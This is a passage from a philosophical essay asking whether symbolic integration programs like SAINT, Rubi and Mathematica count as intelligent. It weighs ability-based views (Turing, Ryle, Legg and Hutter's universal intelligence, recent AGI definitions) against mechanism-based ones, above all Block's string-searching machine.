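The two best-known commercial systems mix these approaches. Mathematica uses an extended version of Risch's procedure where it can, and otherwise simplifies the integrand by heuristics and matches it against patterns. Maple's methods include a lookup table, derivative-divides, integration by parts and a version of Risch's procedure. Neither system normally shows how it got an answer, and Norman and Jeffrey complain that users of commercial systems can't inspect the code. Rubi can almost automatically list the rules it applied.

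### Test results

The newest full edition of the independent tests is from summer 2024 (Abbasi, 2025, *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests*). By then the collection had grown to 106,812 integrals, tested on nine systems. According to Norman and Jeffrey's summary of the results, the commercial systems solve the most integrals, and the free ones, except for Rubi, solve considerably fewer.

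The table below compares the more detailed summer 2023 edition with a smaller test described in Abbasi (2023), *fyi, MIT Integration Bee problems added to CAS integration tests*. In the Integration Bee, MIT students solve integrals under time limits. Abbasi ran 316 of the contest's problems in March 2023. An A grade means the answer is at most twice as long as the best known one and uses no functions more advanced than necessary.

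| System | Solved, 85,963 integrals | Grade A, 85,963 integrals | Solved, 316 Bee problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 98.23% | 75.34% | 98.73% |
| Rubi | 94.22% | 87.36% | 93.35% |
| Maple | 86.61% | 60.52% | 94.3% |
| FriCAS | 80.89% | 49.95% | 96.52% |
| Giac | 59.03% | 38.63% | 91.77% |
| Maxima | 57.28% | 39.70% | 92.41% |
| MuPAD | 57.09% | not graded | 89.56% |
| SymPy | 43.56% | 25.87% | 82.28% |

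Rubi fails more often than Mathematica but tends to give neater answers. On the large test, it averaged 0.28 seconds per solved integral, compared with 2.31 seconds for Mathematica. By late April 2023, Abbasi had added five problems to the Bee set and updated some of the software. Mathematica then solved 99.38% of the set and Rubi 94.08%.

The scores depend heavily on who chose the integrals. Most integrals in the large test come from Rubi's own test suite, which Rich built to cover the different cases of every rule. In 2021, Rubi solved 99.52% of the problems. Abbasi then added about 10,000 more from Waldek Hebisch, who works on FriCAS. These were derivatives of randomly generated functions. Rubi's score fell to 94.21%, while FriCAS's rose from 68.70% to 79.33%.

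Rich wasn't much troubled by this. In the discussion of Abbasi's Bee results, he called such problems "contrived", since anyone can produce a complicated integrand by differentiating a simple formula. He aimed to cover every member of certain general families of integrals, and one family could take hundreds of rules. That aim is sensible for a practical tool, but it means that a missing rule can stop Rubi on a fairly simple problem. Rubi failed on cos x·cosh x + sin x·sinh x because it had no rule for products of ordinary and hyperbolic trigonometric functions. After Abbasi rewrote cos x·cosh x using exponentials, Rubi integrated it.

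Some failures have little to do with mathematical ability. Like SIN in 1967, Maxima sometimes stops to prompt the user for information about an unknown constant, such as whether it is positive. Nobody was there to answer during the automatic tests, so Abbasi counted 4,742 of these prompts as failures, about 5.5% of the large test.

### Comparison with people

These tables include only programs. Abbasi gives no student results for the Bee problems, so the scores don't show how Mathematica compares with MIT students. The programs' task also differed somewhat from the students'. Abbasi estimates that perhaps half of the problems were definite integrals, whose answer is the area under a curve between two points, but he ran them all as indefinite integrals, whose answer is a formula.

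This can make a problem much harder. One of the integrands is

√x / (√(2012 − x) + √x).

A student can integrate this from 0 to 2012 by using symmetry. Replacing x by 2012 − x gives a fraction that sums to 1 with the original, so the integral is half of 2012, or 1006. The student doesn't need the formula that Abbasi required, which Maxima, Giac and SymPy all failed to find. However, the programs had minutes of computing time for each problem and didn't have to write on a board.

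No system solved

(2018x²⁰¹⁷ + 2017x²⁰¹⁶) / (x⁴⁰³⁶ + 2x⁴⁰³⁵ + x⁴⁰³⁴ + 1).

If u = x²⁰¹⁸ + x²⁰¹⁷, the numerator is u′ and the denominator is 1 + u², so the integral is arctan u. A good student could see this in a few seconds. Since the integrand is a rational function, a program with a complete decision procedure would also solve it eventually, but FriCAS ran out of time. The programs probably missed the substitution and used general methods for rational functions, which are slow when the denominator has degree 4,036.

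On another Bee problem, Mathematica does something close to brute force. Burbery's *Mathematica vs 2022 MIT Integration Bee Qualifying Exam* describes the integral of x² − ⌊x⌋⌈x⌉ from 0 to 2022, where the brackets mean rounding x down and up to whole numbers. The function has a different formula between each pair of neighbouring whole numbers, which makes 2,022 pieces. Mathematica gave the correct answer, 674, after Burbery raised its limit on the number of separate cases to 10,000. But each piece contributes exactly 1/3, so a student who notices this can simply divide 2,022 by 3.

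The closest thing to a direct comparison with a person in Moses's thesis is informal. Harold McIntosh, a physicist, had solved eleven fairly difficult integrals with the help of a printed table. SIN also solved them, "after some prodding", and revealed minor errors in McIntosh's answers. This is good evidence that SIN could be useful to a physicist, but it doesn't show how SIN ranked among people who were good at integration, since it involved only one person and Moses had to help the program. When Moses compares SIN to an expert, he is describing his goal for the program, and he didn't test any experts.

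The programs use the four main methods as follows:

| Method | Main method of | Also used by |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | ITALU | SAINT, for standard forms; SIN, for basic operations; Maple |
| Search | SAINT | SIN, for integration by parts; Rubi, inside pattern matching |
| Rules | SIN, Rubi | SAINT, Mathematica, Maple |
| Decision procedure | FriCAS, in part | SIN, for certain forms; Mathematica and Maple, in part |

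## Intelligence as ability

On the ability-based view, the differences between SAINT's search, Rubi's rules and FriCAS's decision procedure matter only because they affect which integrals the programs can solve. Slagle judged SAINT this way, concluding that a machine can behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a person. SAINT solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's calculus finals. Most people would say that a first-year student who did the same had done something intelligent, so by Slagle's standard SAINT had too.

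A pocket calculator also meets this standard, because a person who multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would amaze us. But few people think that a calculator is intelligent. Someone who holds the ability-based view can either accept that the calculator is intelligent at multiplication or require more than one impressive ability, as most well-known versions of the view do.

### Turing and Ryle

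In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether a machine can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The judge can ask about anything, so Mathematica would fail because it can't hold an ordinary conversation.

Failing the Turing test wouldn't show that Mathematica is unintelligent, because Turing was willing to treat passing as sufficient for intelligence but not as necessary. Block quotes Turing's remark that a person pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing thought a machine might likewise do something we ought to describe as thinking, but so differently from a person that it failed the test. Even people can fail, as in a contest Legg and Hutter (2007) mention in *Universal Intelligence*,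 where a judge took a person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

The test also depends on how suspicious the judges are. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the chatbot ELIZA in private. Block thinks it is silly to make the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are. He considers a version without the judge, in which a system has conversational intelligence if it would respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He doubts that anyone can define "sensible" without circularity, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can be done. This problem hardly arises in integration, since we can usually check an answer by differentiating it.

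Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contains a more general version of the view. Ryle says that when we judge whether someone has done something intelligently, we are asking about the person's "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not about causes. He treats such properties like the brittleness of glass, which on his account is just the fact that the glass breaks easily, not a state inside the glass that makes it break.

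Intelligence is a disposition that shows itself in many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in one. A student who is intelligent at calculus gets right answers, notices her own slips, adapts a technique that doesn't quite fit, gives up on a hopeless approach, and can tell a friend why it was hopeless. Integration programs have some of these dispositions. SAINT left unpromising branches, SIN could sometimes prove that an integral had no elementary answer, and Rubi can list its steps. None of them could explain a step to someone confused about it. On an account like Ryle's, the programs are intelligent to some extent, and we find out how intelligent by trying them on more kinds of task.

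### The case for ignoring mechanism

The best argument for the ability-based view starts from how we judge intelligence in people and animals. Legg and Hutter mention a friend who gets an A in calculus and a cat that hides when it hears the word "vet". We call both intelligent without examining their brains, and people made such judgements long before anyone knew what neurons were. If we later learned that our friend's brain was organised unusually, we would still call the friend intelligent.

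The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, reasons similarly about Martians and robots. If a Martian or a robot could use a human language as we do, we would be as justified in crediting it with implicit knowledge of how the language works as we are in crediting a person with it, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Insisting that a machine work the way we do would be chauvinism, since we don't apply that condition to anyone else.

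This is a good argument against requiring a human mechanism. But someone might require only a rough outline of a mechanism, which people, Martians and some machines could share. Barack and Jaegle reply that an outline with enough detail left out may be no different from a description of what the system is disposed to do, and that different intelligent systems might not share even an outline. These are reasonable objections to requiring any one outline, but not to Block's weaker view, which only rules out some processes.

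The comparison with people also assumes that whoever does well on an intelligence test isn't just a collection of separate procedures, one for each type of question. Legg and Hutter point out that this is obviously true of a person, or even an ape, but may be false of a computer. Programmers could write one routine for number sequences, another for shapes and another for verbal analogies, and the resulting program might get a respectable IQ score while being almost useless at anything else. So the same score can justify different conclusions about a person and a program. Someone who holds the ability-based view can accept this, since the two differ in what they can do outside the test.

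### Can we describe an ability without looking inside?

The ability-based view needs a way to describe what a system can do without referring to how it does it. The simplest way is to list what the system would output for each input. Block calls this a disposition, at least as a first approximation. SAINT's disposition would be a long list of facts such as "if someone enters 1/x, SAINT returns log x".

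Intelligent systems can lack the disposition to behave intelligently, though. A mathematician may be paralysed, or may pretend to be bad at integrals to avoid helping with her nephew's homework. Block therefore suggests that the ability-based view should define intelligence by capacities rather than dispositions. A description of a capacity also mentions internal states. It says that if the system is in a certain state and receives a certain input, it produces a certain output. For people, these states include wanting to answer and having working muscles, while for a machine, intact fuses may be enough.

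The next problem is to decide which internal states the list may mention. SAINT failed on cos √x because it had no rule for substituting a new variable for the root. If Slagle had added the rule, SAINT could presumably have integrated the function, but that doesn't mean it already had the capacity to do so. By that reasoning, any computer would have the capacity to do whatever some program could make it do, which is absurd. Block gives the example of Jimmy Carter, who doesn't have the capacity to bear children even though surgeons might conceivably have given him a womb.

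We can respect this difference by allowing repairs to SAINT's fuses but not additions to its rules. But then we have to know which parts of the machine are fuses and which are rules, so a description of the ability has to include a little about how the machine works inside. Barack and Jaegle discuss a case that raises the same problem for dispositions. Suppose a wire goes dead whenever someone connects it to a battery. It seems disposed to conduct electricity, but the statement "if someone connected it to a battery, it would conduct" is false. Similarly, a copy of Mathematica that shut down whenever anyone typed an integral sign would never integrate anything, though all its rules would still be there. To say that it can integrate, we have to say something about what it contains.

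A list of inputs and outputs also can't express claims about unlimited ability. A complete decision procedure for rational functions can integrate every one of them, but no actual computer can, because some are too long to fit in its memory. We mean that the procedure would succeed with enough memory and time. Block makes this point about the claim that people can understand sentences of any length. To state such a claim, we have to separate the mechanism from the memory that limits it, which a list of inputs and outputs doesn't do.

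The ability-based view still differs from the mechanism-based view, because the internal states here are conditions for exercising an ability and need not be what makes the ability intelligent. Block himself says that a behaviourist (someone who analyses the mind in terms of behaviour) could describe these states in physiological terms, perhaps quite vaguely. But Ryle's hope of describing intelligence purely by what people would do in different circumstances looks too optimistic.

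Barack and Jaegle prefer the word "disposition" to "capacity" because they worry that having a capacity may mean reaching a certain standard, as when we say that someone who makes terrible pancakes can't make pancakes. That would rule out the lowest degrees of intelligence at a task. Their choice of word suits integration programs, which often produce correct answers that are much longer than necessary. We can say that such a program is somewhat worse at integration without deciding whether it "can" integrate.

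### Legg and Hutter's measure

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted to place any machine or animal on a single scale of intelligence. They informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turn this definition into a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

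We can treat integration as an environment too. Each observation is an integrand and each action is a formula. The environment differentiates the formula and gives a reward of 1/100 if the result matches the integrand. It stops after a hundred problems, so the total reward can't exceed 1.

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

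- E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could specify, including environments that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight.
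- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all get the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They illustrate this with an intelligence test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. The test counts 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that uses Occam's razor will do well in simple environments, so it will score higher under this weighting.

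Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 3, 5 and 6. An integration program gets all of the available reward in the environment with complexity 5 and none in the other two. A generalist gets half of the available reward in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Integrator's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a simple pattern | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
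| Integration | 5 | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A board game | 6 | 0.015625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.031** | **0.086** |

The generalist's total is nearly three times as high, although it is only half as good at integration. So someone with a purely ability-based view can deny that a superhuman integrator has much intelligence without mentioning search, rules or anything else about how it works.

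Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would have a very low score because it can only play chess. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people modified it. The same goes for SAINT. If we asked a calculus student for a formula whose derivative is twice the given one, she would double her usual answer, but SAINT had no way to take in such a request.

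### Problems with the weights

The real weight of integration would be far smaller than in the example. If the shortest program for an integration environment took 1,000 bits, about as much space as 125 typed characters, its weight would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰, and integrating perfectly would add practically nothing to a system's score. The same is true of speaking French or planning a holiday, which also take many bits to specify. Any single ability that people care about makes almost no difference to the score, most of which comes from very simple environments.

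This has some odd consequences. Legg and Hutter conclude that a basic agent is more intelligent than Deep Blue, and it would presumably outrank Mathematica for the same reason. The agent keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one. Legg and Hutter also say it is hard to know how well a human would do, and wonder whether some learning programs might compare well with us. Their position is consistent, but it differs from the ordinary idea that people are the clearest example of general intelligence.

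The complexity of an environment also depends partly on the programming language used to describe it (strictly, on what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine). Suppose the language has differentiation built in, so that the integration environment in the example has complexity 2 instead of 5 and the others stay the same. The integrator now scores 0.25 and the generalist about 0.195, so their order is reversed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change which agent counts as more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but admit that nobody has found an elegant solution.

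No one can calculate an agent's exact score under Legg and Hutter's formula, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Hutter regard the formula as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

Barack and Jaegle define intelligence by ability but deny that there is a common scale for it, and they list universal intelligence among the measures they reject. On their view, a perfect integrator is as intelligent as anything could be at integration, and there is no further question about how intelligent it is overall. Requiring breadth therefore adds to the ability-based view and needs its own justification. Deep Blue's inability to cope with new rules is a fairly good one, since we tend to admire people less when their skill fails after a small change.

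On this measure, breadth is also just the range of environments a program handles well. Suppose we combine three narrow programs, each perfect in one of the three environments, with a switch that detects the environment and runs the right program. The bundle scores 0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.015625, or about 0.172, which is twice the generalist's score. The formula doesn't require the abilities to have a common source. Someone who thinks a bundle of tricks can't be intelligent, however many it contains, has to argue for that on grounds other than this measure.

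### AIXI and brute force

Legg and Hutter show that the agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with every environment in E, each with its weight. As observations and rewards come in, it calculates how likely each environment is to be the real one. Before each action, it evaluates every course the interaction could take and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

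AIXI would start with no knowledge of calculus if it were put in the integration environment. But one of its infinitely many hypotheses is that the environment rewards formulas whose derivative is the integrand, and this hypothesis would become much more probable after AIXI happened to give a few correct answers. AIXI could then choose its answers by evaluating every string of symbols it could send, without needing any of Slagle's heuristics.

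AIXI is an idealised form of brute-force search. It gives more weight to simple hypotheses but doesn't leave any out. No computer could run it, because the weights can't be computed in general. Even a version limited to programs of exactly 1,000 bits would have to consider more than 10³⁰⁰ of them.

Anyone who accepts this measure therefore can't object to an integration program for using brute force. Legg and Hutter remark that chess "can be largely reduced to brute force search", but that isn't why Deep Blue scores low. It would have scored well if the same kind of search had worked in a wide enough range of environments.

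Block's string-searching machine, which converses using replies that its programmers stored in advance, challenges Legg and Hutter's definition for the same reason. They accept this, and say it also challenges every other test that looks only at external behaviour. They reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they want to measure.

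Legg and Hutter's definition would count some lookup tables as extraordinarily intelligent, so they couldn't have argued that a lookup table would get a low score. The weights on all the environments add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in each environment. So a finite number of environments, followed for a finite time, account for almost all of AIXI's score. In that time, only finitely many histories of actions, observations and rewards are possible. A table that listed AIXI's action for each history would therefore score almost as well as AIXI, although nobody could build one.

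Legg and Hutter's answer makes sense if the aim is to build useful machines. It is a weak argument against Block, who agrees that his machine performs well but denies that this is enough for intelligence. Legg and Hutter take the same approach to understanding. If understanding affects what a system can do, their measure already reflects it, and if it doesn't, they say it is of no practical concern. For example, a student who understands what an integral means can use one to find the area of a field. A program that couldn't do this would earn less reward in environments that require it.

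### Breadth in recent definitions

Recent ability-based definitions mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper uses a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. It divides the total score equally among ten broad abilities, at 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed.

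Calculus is one of five parts of mathematics. If these count equally, as the five parts of general knowledge do, a program that could do all of calculus and nothing else would score 2%. The score is low because the program lacks most of what an educated adult can do, which is a much more familiar reason than the one for its low score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues score GPT-4, a language model from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10% for mathematics but nothing for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes general intelligence to require adequate ability in every domain, and compares the scores that models get under different ways of averaging. An ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but a geometric average, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the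 tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. A person with severe amnesia who can't form new memories but can still reason and hold a conversation would also score zero. It would be strange to say that she has no intelligence, so a strict requirement of breadth seems too strong, at least if "intelligent" means having thought or reason at all.

Another option is to rate ability on more than one dimension instead of combining everything into one number. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes "Levels of AGI", a framework by Morris and colleagues that separates depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). Mathematica's integrator has great depth and very little breadth. This description is more informative than 2%, and probably closer to what people mean when they call such a program brilliant but narrow.

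Even a definition based on test scores can contain a condition on mechanism. In their summary, Hendrycks and colleagues describe on-the-spot reasoning as solving new problems "without relying exclusively on previously learned schemas". This is a condition on the process, and it might exclude a program that solved a new integral with its stock of rules. Later they describe the problems as ones that learned habits alone can't solve, which is a condition on the test. The second wording fits the ability-based view better, but it is hard to apply to machines, because a problem that is new to every student may be routine for a program with 6,700 rules.

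*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. Integration programs do nothing until someone enters an integral, so they have at most a capacity that people decide when to use.

The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues used a similar standard to argue that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Their comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), requires both breadth and depth, but not perfection. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look at increasingly demanding levels of evidence instead of a single decisive test. The lowest level is Turing's test, and the next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem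 solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. They think that the best large language models, which are programs trained to predict text, meet both. Briefly's piece of the same title reproduces their claim that judges in a 2025 Turing test took one such model, GPT-4.5, for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

An integration program doesn't reach even the lowest level, so Chen and colleagues can say that language models are generally intelligent and Mathematica isn't, even though Mathematica may well be better at integrals.

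Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) with flexibility in the real world. The blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) lists three objections from Capraro. Two of them are that the people making these claims have replaced robustness, generalisation and reliability with benchmark performance, and that doing well on benchmarks is different from being able to handle novelty. Both are disagreements about what the models can do, and someone who holds the ability-based view could accept either. Rubi is a small example of the same problem, since its score fell when Abbasi added integrals from another source.

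Capraro's remaining objection, which would apply even if the models never failed, is that the same output can come from completely different processes. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, also objects to comparing minds and language models by their outputs. He argues that we get our concept of intelligence from human minds, whose workings we don't fully understand, whereas people designed the models and know the principles they operate on. But it isn't clear why this should matter. If Martian scientists came to understand our brains completely, we wouldn't become any less intelligent. Chen and colleagues can agree that people and language models work differently, just as Dummett agreed about the Martians. For the difference to count against the models, Capraro and Vannacci need to explain what about a process could make good performance unintelligent.

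## Intelligence as a kind of internal process

Capraro and Vannacci still need to explain how a process could make good performance unintelligent. In 1981, Block described a process that he thought clearly did this.

Philosophers already had good objections to defining mental states by behaviour, but Block thought that these didn't refute the claim that intelligent behaviour is sufficient for intelligence. A good enough actor can behave exactly as if he were in pain when he isn't, so pain behaviour isn't sufficient for pain. But someone who could fake intelligence well enough to reply sensibly to any remark would apparently have to be intelligent. Block therefore looked for something unintelligent that could reply just as well.

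### The string-searching machine

Suppose a judge and a machine converse by keyboard for an hour. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and nobody can type infinitely fast, so only finitely many strings of sentences could be typed in that time. Block imagines a large team of programmers going through all of them and keeping each one in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense, whether or not the judge's side does. The programmers use their judgement about what is sensible, and a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the judge asked for nonsense.

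The machine stores the strings that the programmers kept. When the judge types a remark, A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It always finds a suitable string, because the programmers kept every sensible one.

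In another version, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might type next, and so on until the hour is up. These replies form a tree, and each conversation is a path down it. Block suggests that the programmers could keep the replies consistent by imagining how his Aunt Bubbles would answer. If the judge asks her to explain general relativity, she tells him to ask her nephew, the professor.

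A small tree shows how this can work even for questions that seem to need memory. Suppose the judge types only two remarks, and each is either "Hello" or "What did I just say?". The tree contains six replies, two for the first remark and four for the second. "What did I just say?" occurs twice on the second level. After "Hello", the stored reply is "You said hello". After an earlier "What did I just say?", it is "You asked me the same thing". The machine gives the right reply in both cases just by keeping its place in the tree.

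Block's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

The first premise is that the machine has the capacity to produce sensible replies, even though its programmers wrote all of them. Block contrasts it with a two-way radio, which emits sensible replies when a clever person is at the other end but has no capacity to produce them itself, because the person has to hear each question first. The machine selects its replies internally, and nothing the judge types reaches the programmers, who might all have died before the conversation began.

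Another objection is that the machine can only pass a test of limited length. Block answers that people have limits too, since none of us could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. With unlimited memory and patience we could perhaps go on forever, whereas the machine would still run out of strings. Block accepts this but replies that it is already a claim about what goes on inside us, like the claim about sentences of any length. This is a good reply, and the first premise seems safe as long as we allow a machine too large to exist, which is reasonable when the question is what "intelligent" means.

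### What the argument excludes

To get from this conclusion to the mechanism-based view, Block needs two systems with the same abilities, only one of which is intelligent. He admits that he hasn't quite described such a pair, because a machine that always replies sensibly might not reply as any real person would. But the programmers could use a psychological theory to work out exactly what his aunt would say in every situation. The machine would then give the same replies as the aunt, so if only she is intelligent, the reason must be how she produces them.

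The argument extends beyond typing. Block imagines a Martian whose eyes work like film cameras and send pictures made of black and white dots to its brain. There are finitely many pictures of a given size, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence, and do the same for the other senses. A robot with these stored movements would behave as intelligently as the Martian in every situation.

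Block concludes that at least one kind of process can't produce intelligent behaviour. He doesn't require any particular kind, so he can call his Martian trading partners intelligent although their minds work differently from ours. He thinks of the difference as a series of engineering choices. For example, a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences could apply rules directly to English, or it could first translate the sentences into an artificial language, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. It would be silly to say that only one of these designs could be intelligent. For the same reason, someone who accepts Block's argument can't object that FriCAS integrates by a procedure few students would use.

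The material doesn't matter either. Block describes an AND gate, a component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, made from a cat and three mice. The cat pulls on its leash hard enough to let the third mouse reach some cheese only when it can see both of the other mice. An electrical gate works completely differently, but Block treats the two as equivalent because a program depends only on its gates' inputs and outputs. He thinks this is true only of a computer's basic components. So on his view, SAINT would be no less intelligent if it ran on cats and mice, but a different program that gave the same answers might be less intelligent.

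Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, counts Block among those who think that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours. He quotes Block's 2022 remark that every system we are sure is sentient processes information mainly by electrochemical signals. But that remark is about sentience, and Block's 1981 argument about intelligence doesn't depend on it.

### Is the machine really unintelligent?

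Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Several of the objections he considers are to this second premise.

Some readers will suspect that Block has just changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Anyone who finds this out will stop thinking that Jones is a genius, without needing a new meaning of "intelligent".

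This example is weaker than it looks because Jones relies on the grandmasters during the game, just as the radio relies on the person at the other end. He would probably lose quickly if he had to play one of them alone. Someone who holds the ability-based view can therefore say that Jones isn't good at chess without considering how he chooses his moves. Block's machine is different because it does have the ability. The Jones example shows that a performance may be misleading, which we already knew from ELIZA.

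Block gives a better example in a footnote, where the machine comes into existence by a cosmic accident, complete with all its strings. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent, since its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. We can't explain this reaction by crediting the intelligence to the programmers, because there aren't any, so if the machine still seems unintelligent, it must be because of how it works.

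Block also appeals to Hilary Putnam's view that something can look like a typical example of a natural kind without belonging to it. A clear, tasteless liquid, for instance, might turn out not to be water because its chemistry is wrong. But in his later chapter, Block says that intelligence is a functional kind, like a mousetrap, and not a structural kind, like water. A device that is good at catching mice has a strong claim to be a mousetrap however it works, so this comparison seems to favour the ability-based view. Block could reply that he means the functions of states inside the system, such as their roles in planning and solving problems. But a defender of the ability-based view would deny that those are the functions that matter.

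I don't think the charge of stipulation succeeds, but neither does the appeal to natural kinds.

Many people who hear about the machine immediately say that it doesn't think, and they seem to be using the word "think" as they always have. But someone who disagrees with them isn't necessarily confused about what the word means.

A different worry is that we prefer our own kind of processing only because it is ours. Aliens might have a word, "shmintelligence", for their own kind of processing, and say that we have none. Block replies that he objects to the machine's processing because it lacks the "richness" that intelligence needs, not because it differs from ours. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and says he wishes he could say more. He doesn't think he has to, because if a definition of life implied that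 paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a theory of life. That is fair, but it only helps with cases as clear as paper clips. Integration programs are more like viruses, which we would need a theory of life to classify.

Block isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist must agree that God would then exist, but can remain an atheist. In a footnote, Block leans towards a different answer, that string-searching falls below a minimum that anything called intelligence has to meet.

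The comparison with the atheist shows that Block's position is consistent. We have excellent evidence that we aren't string-searchers, since nobody recorded our replies to his arguments in advance and put them in our brains. But if we did find such recordings there, most of us would probably conclude that looking up replies can be a way of thinking, rather than that nobody has ever thought. The second premise therefore seems less certain than Block's remark about the toaster suggests.

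Pelczar believes the wiring between a brain's inputs and outputs is irrelevant to whether the brain thinks. His version of Block's machine is a huge Excel workbook, connected by radio to a human body whose brain has been removed. The first column of each sheet lists possible states of the sense organs, the second gives the body's response to each, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves just as it would have with its own brain, so on the kind of view Pelczar defends, the workbook has a mind.

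This position is also consistent, but it implies that a workbook could believe that voles are mammals just by finding the right cells. Anyone who finds this absurd already accepts Block's second premise, and the toaster comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't.

### Ben-Yami's objection

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. He therefore thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

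If this is right, the machine never had the same abilities as a person. For example, two judges who typed the same remarks to the tree version would get exactly the same replies. If a judge came back the next day, the machine's replies would show no memory of the first conversation. If he asked whether the lamp in Aunt Bubbles's room was on, the machine would give a reply that the programmers had chosen in advance, so the reply could not depend on whether the lamp was on at the time.

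However, more storage would remove these differences. The programmers could prepare for a month of conversation instead of an hour, and the machine would seem to remember yesterday's visit. (We don't call a person with severe amnesia unintelligent for forgetting it.) The robot version could turn its cameras towards the lamp and give the right answer, because its store covers everything it might see. To defeat Block's argument in this way, Ben-Yami would need a behaviour that no finite store could produce in a finite time, and it is hard to think of one.

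The objection works better against the original machine. People use words to talk about what they see and do, and a machine that only exchanges typed messages does very little of this. Someone could reasonably say that its behaviour already shows it isn't an intelligent speaker. Block treats the robot as a simple extension of the typing machine, but his argument needs the robot more than this suggests.

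### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) uses a similar thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* to argue about understanding. He had in mind a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story doesn't say so.

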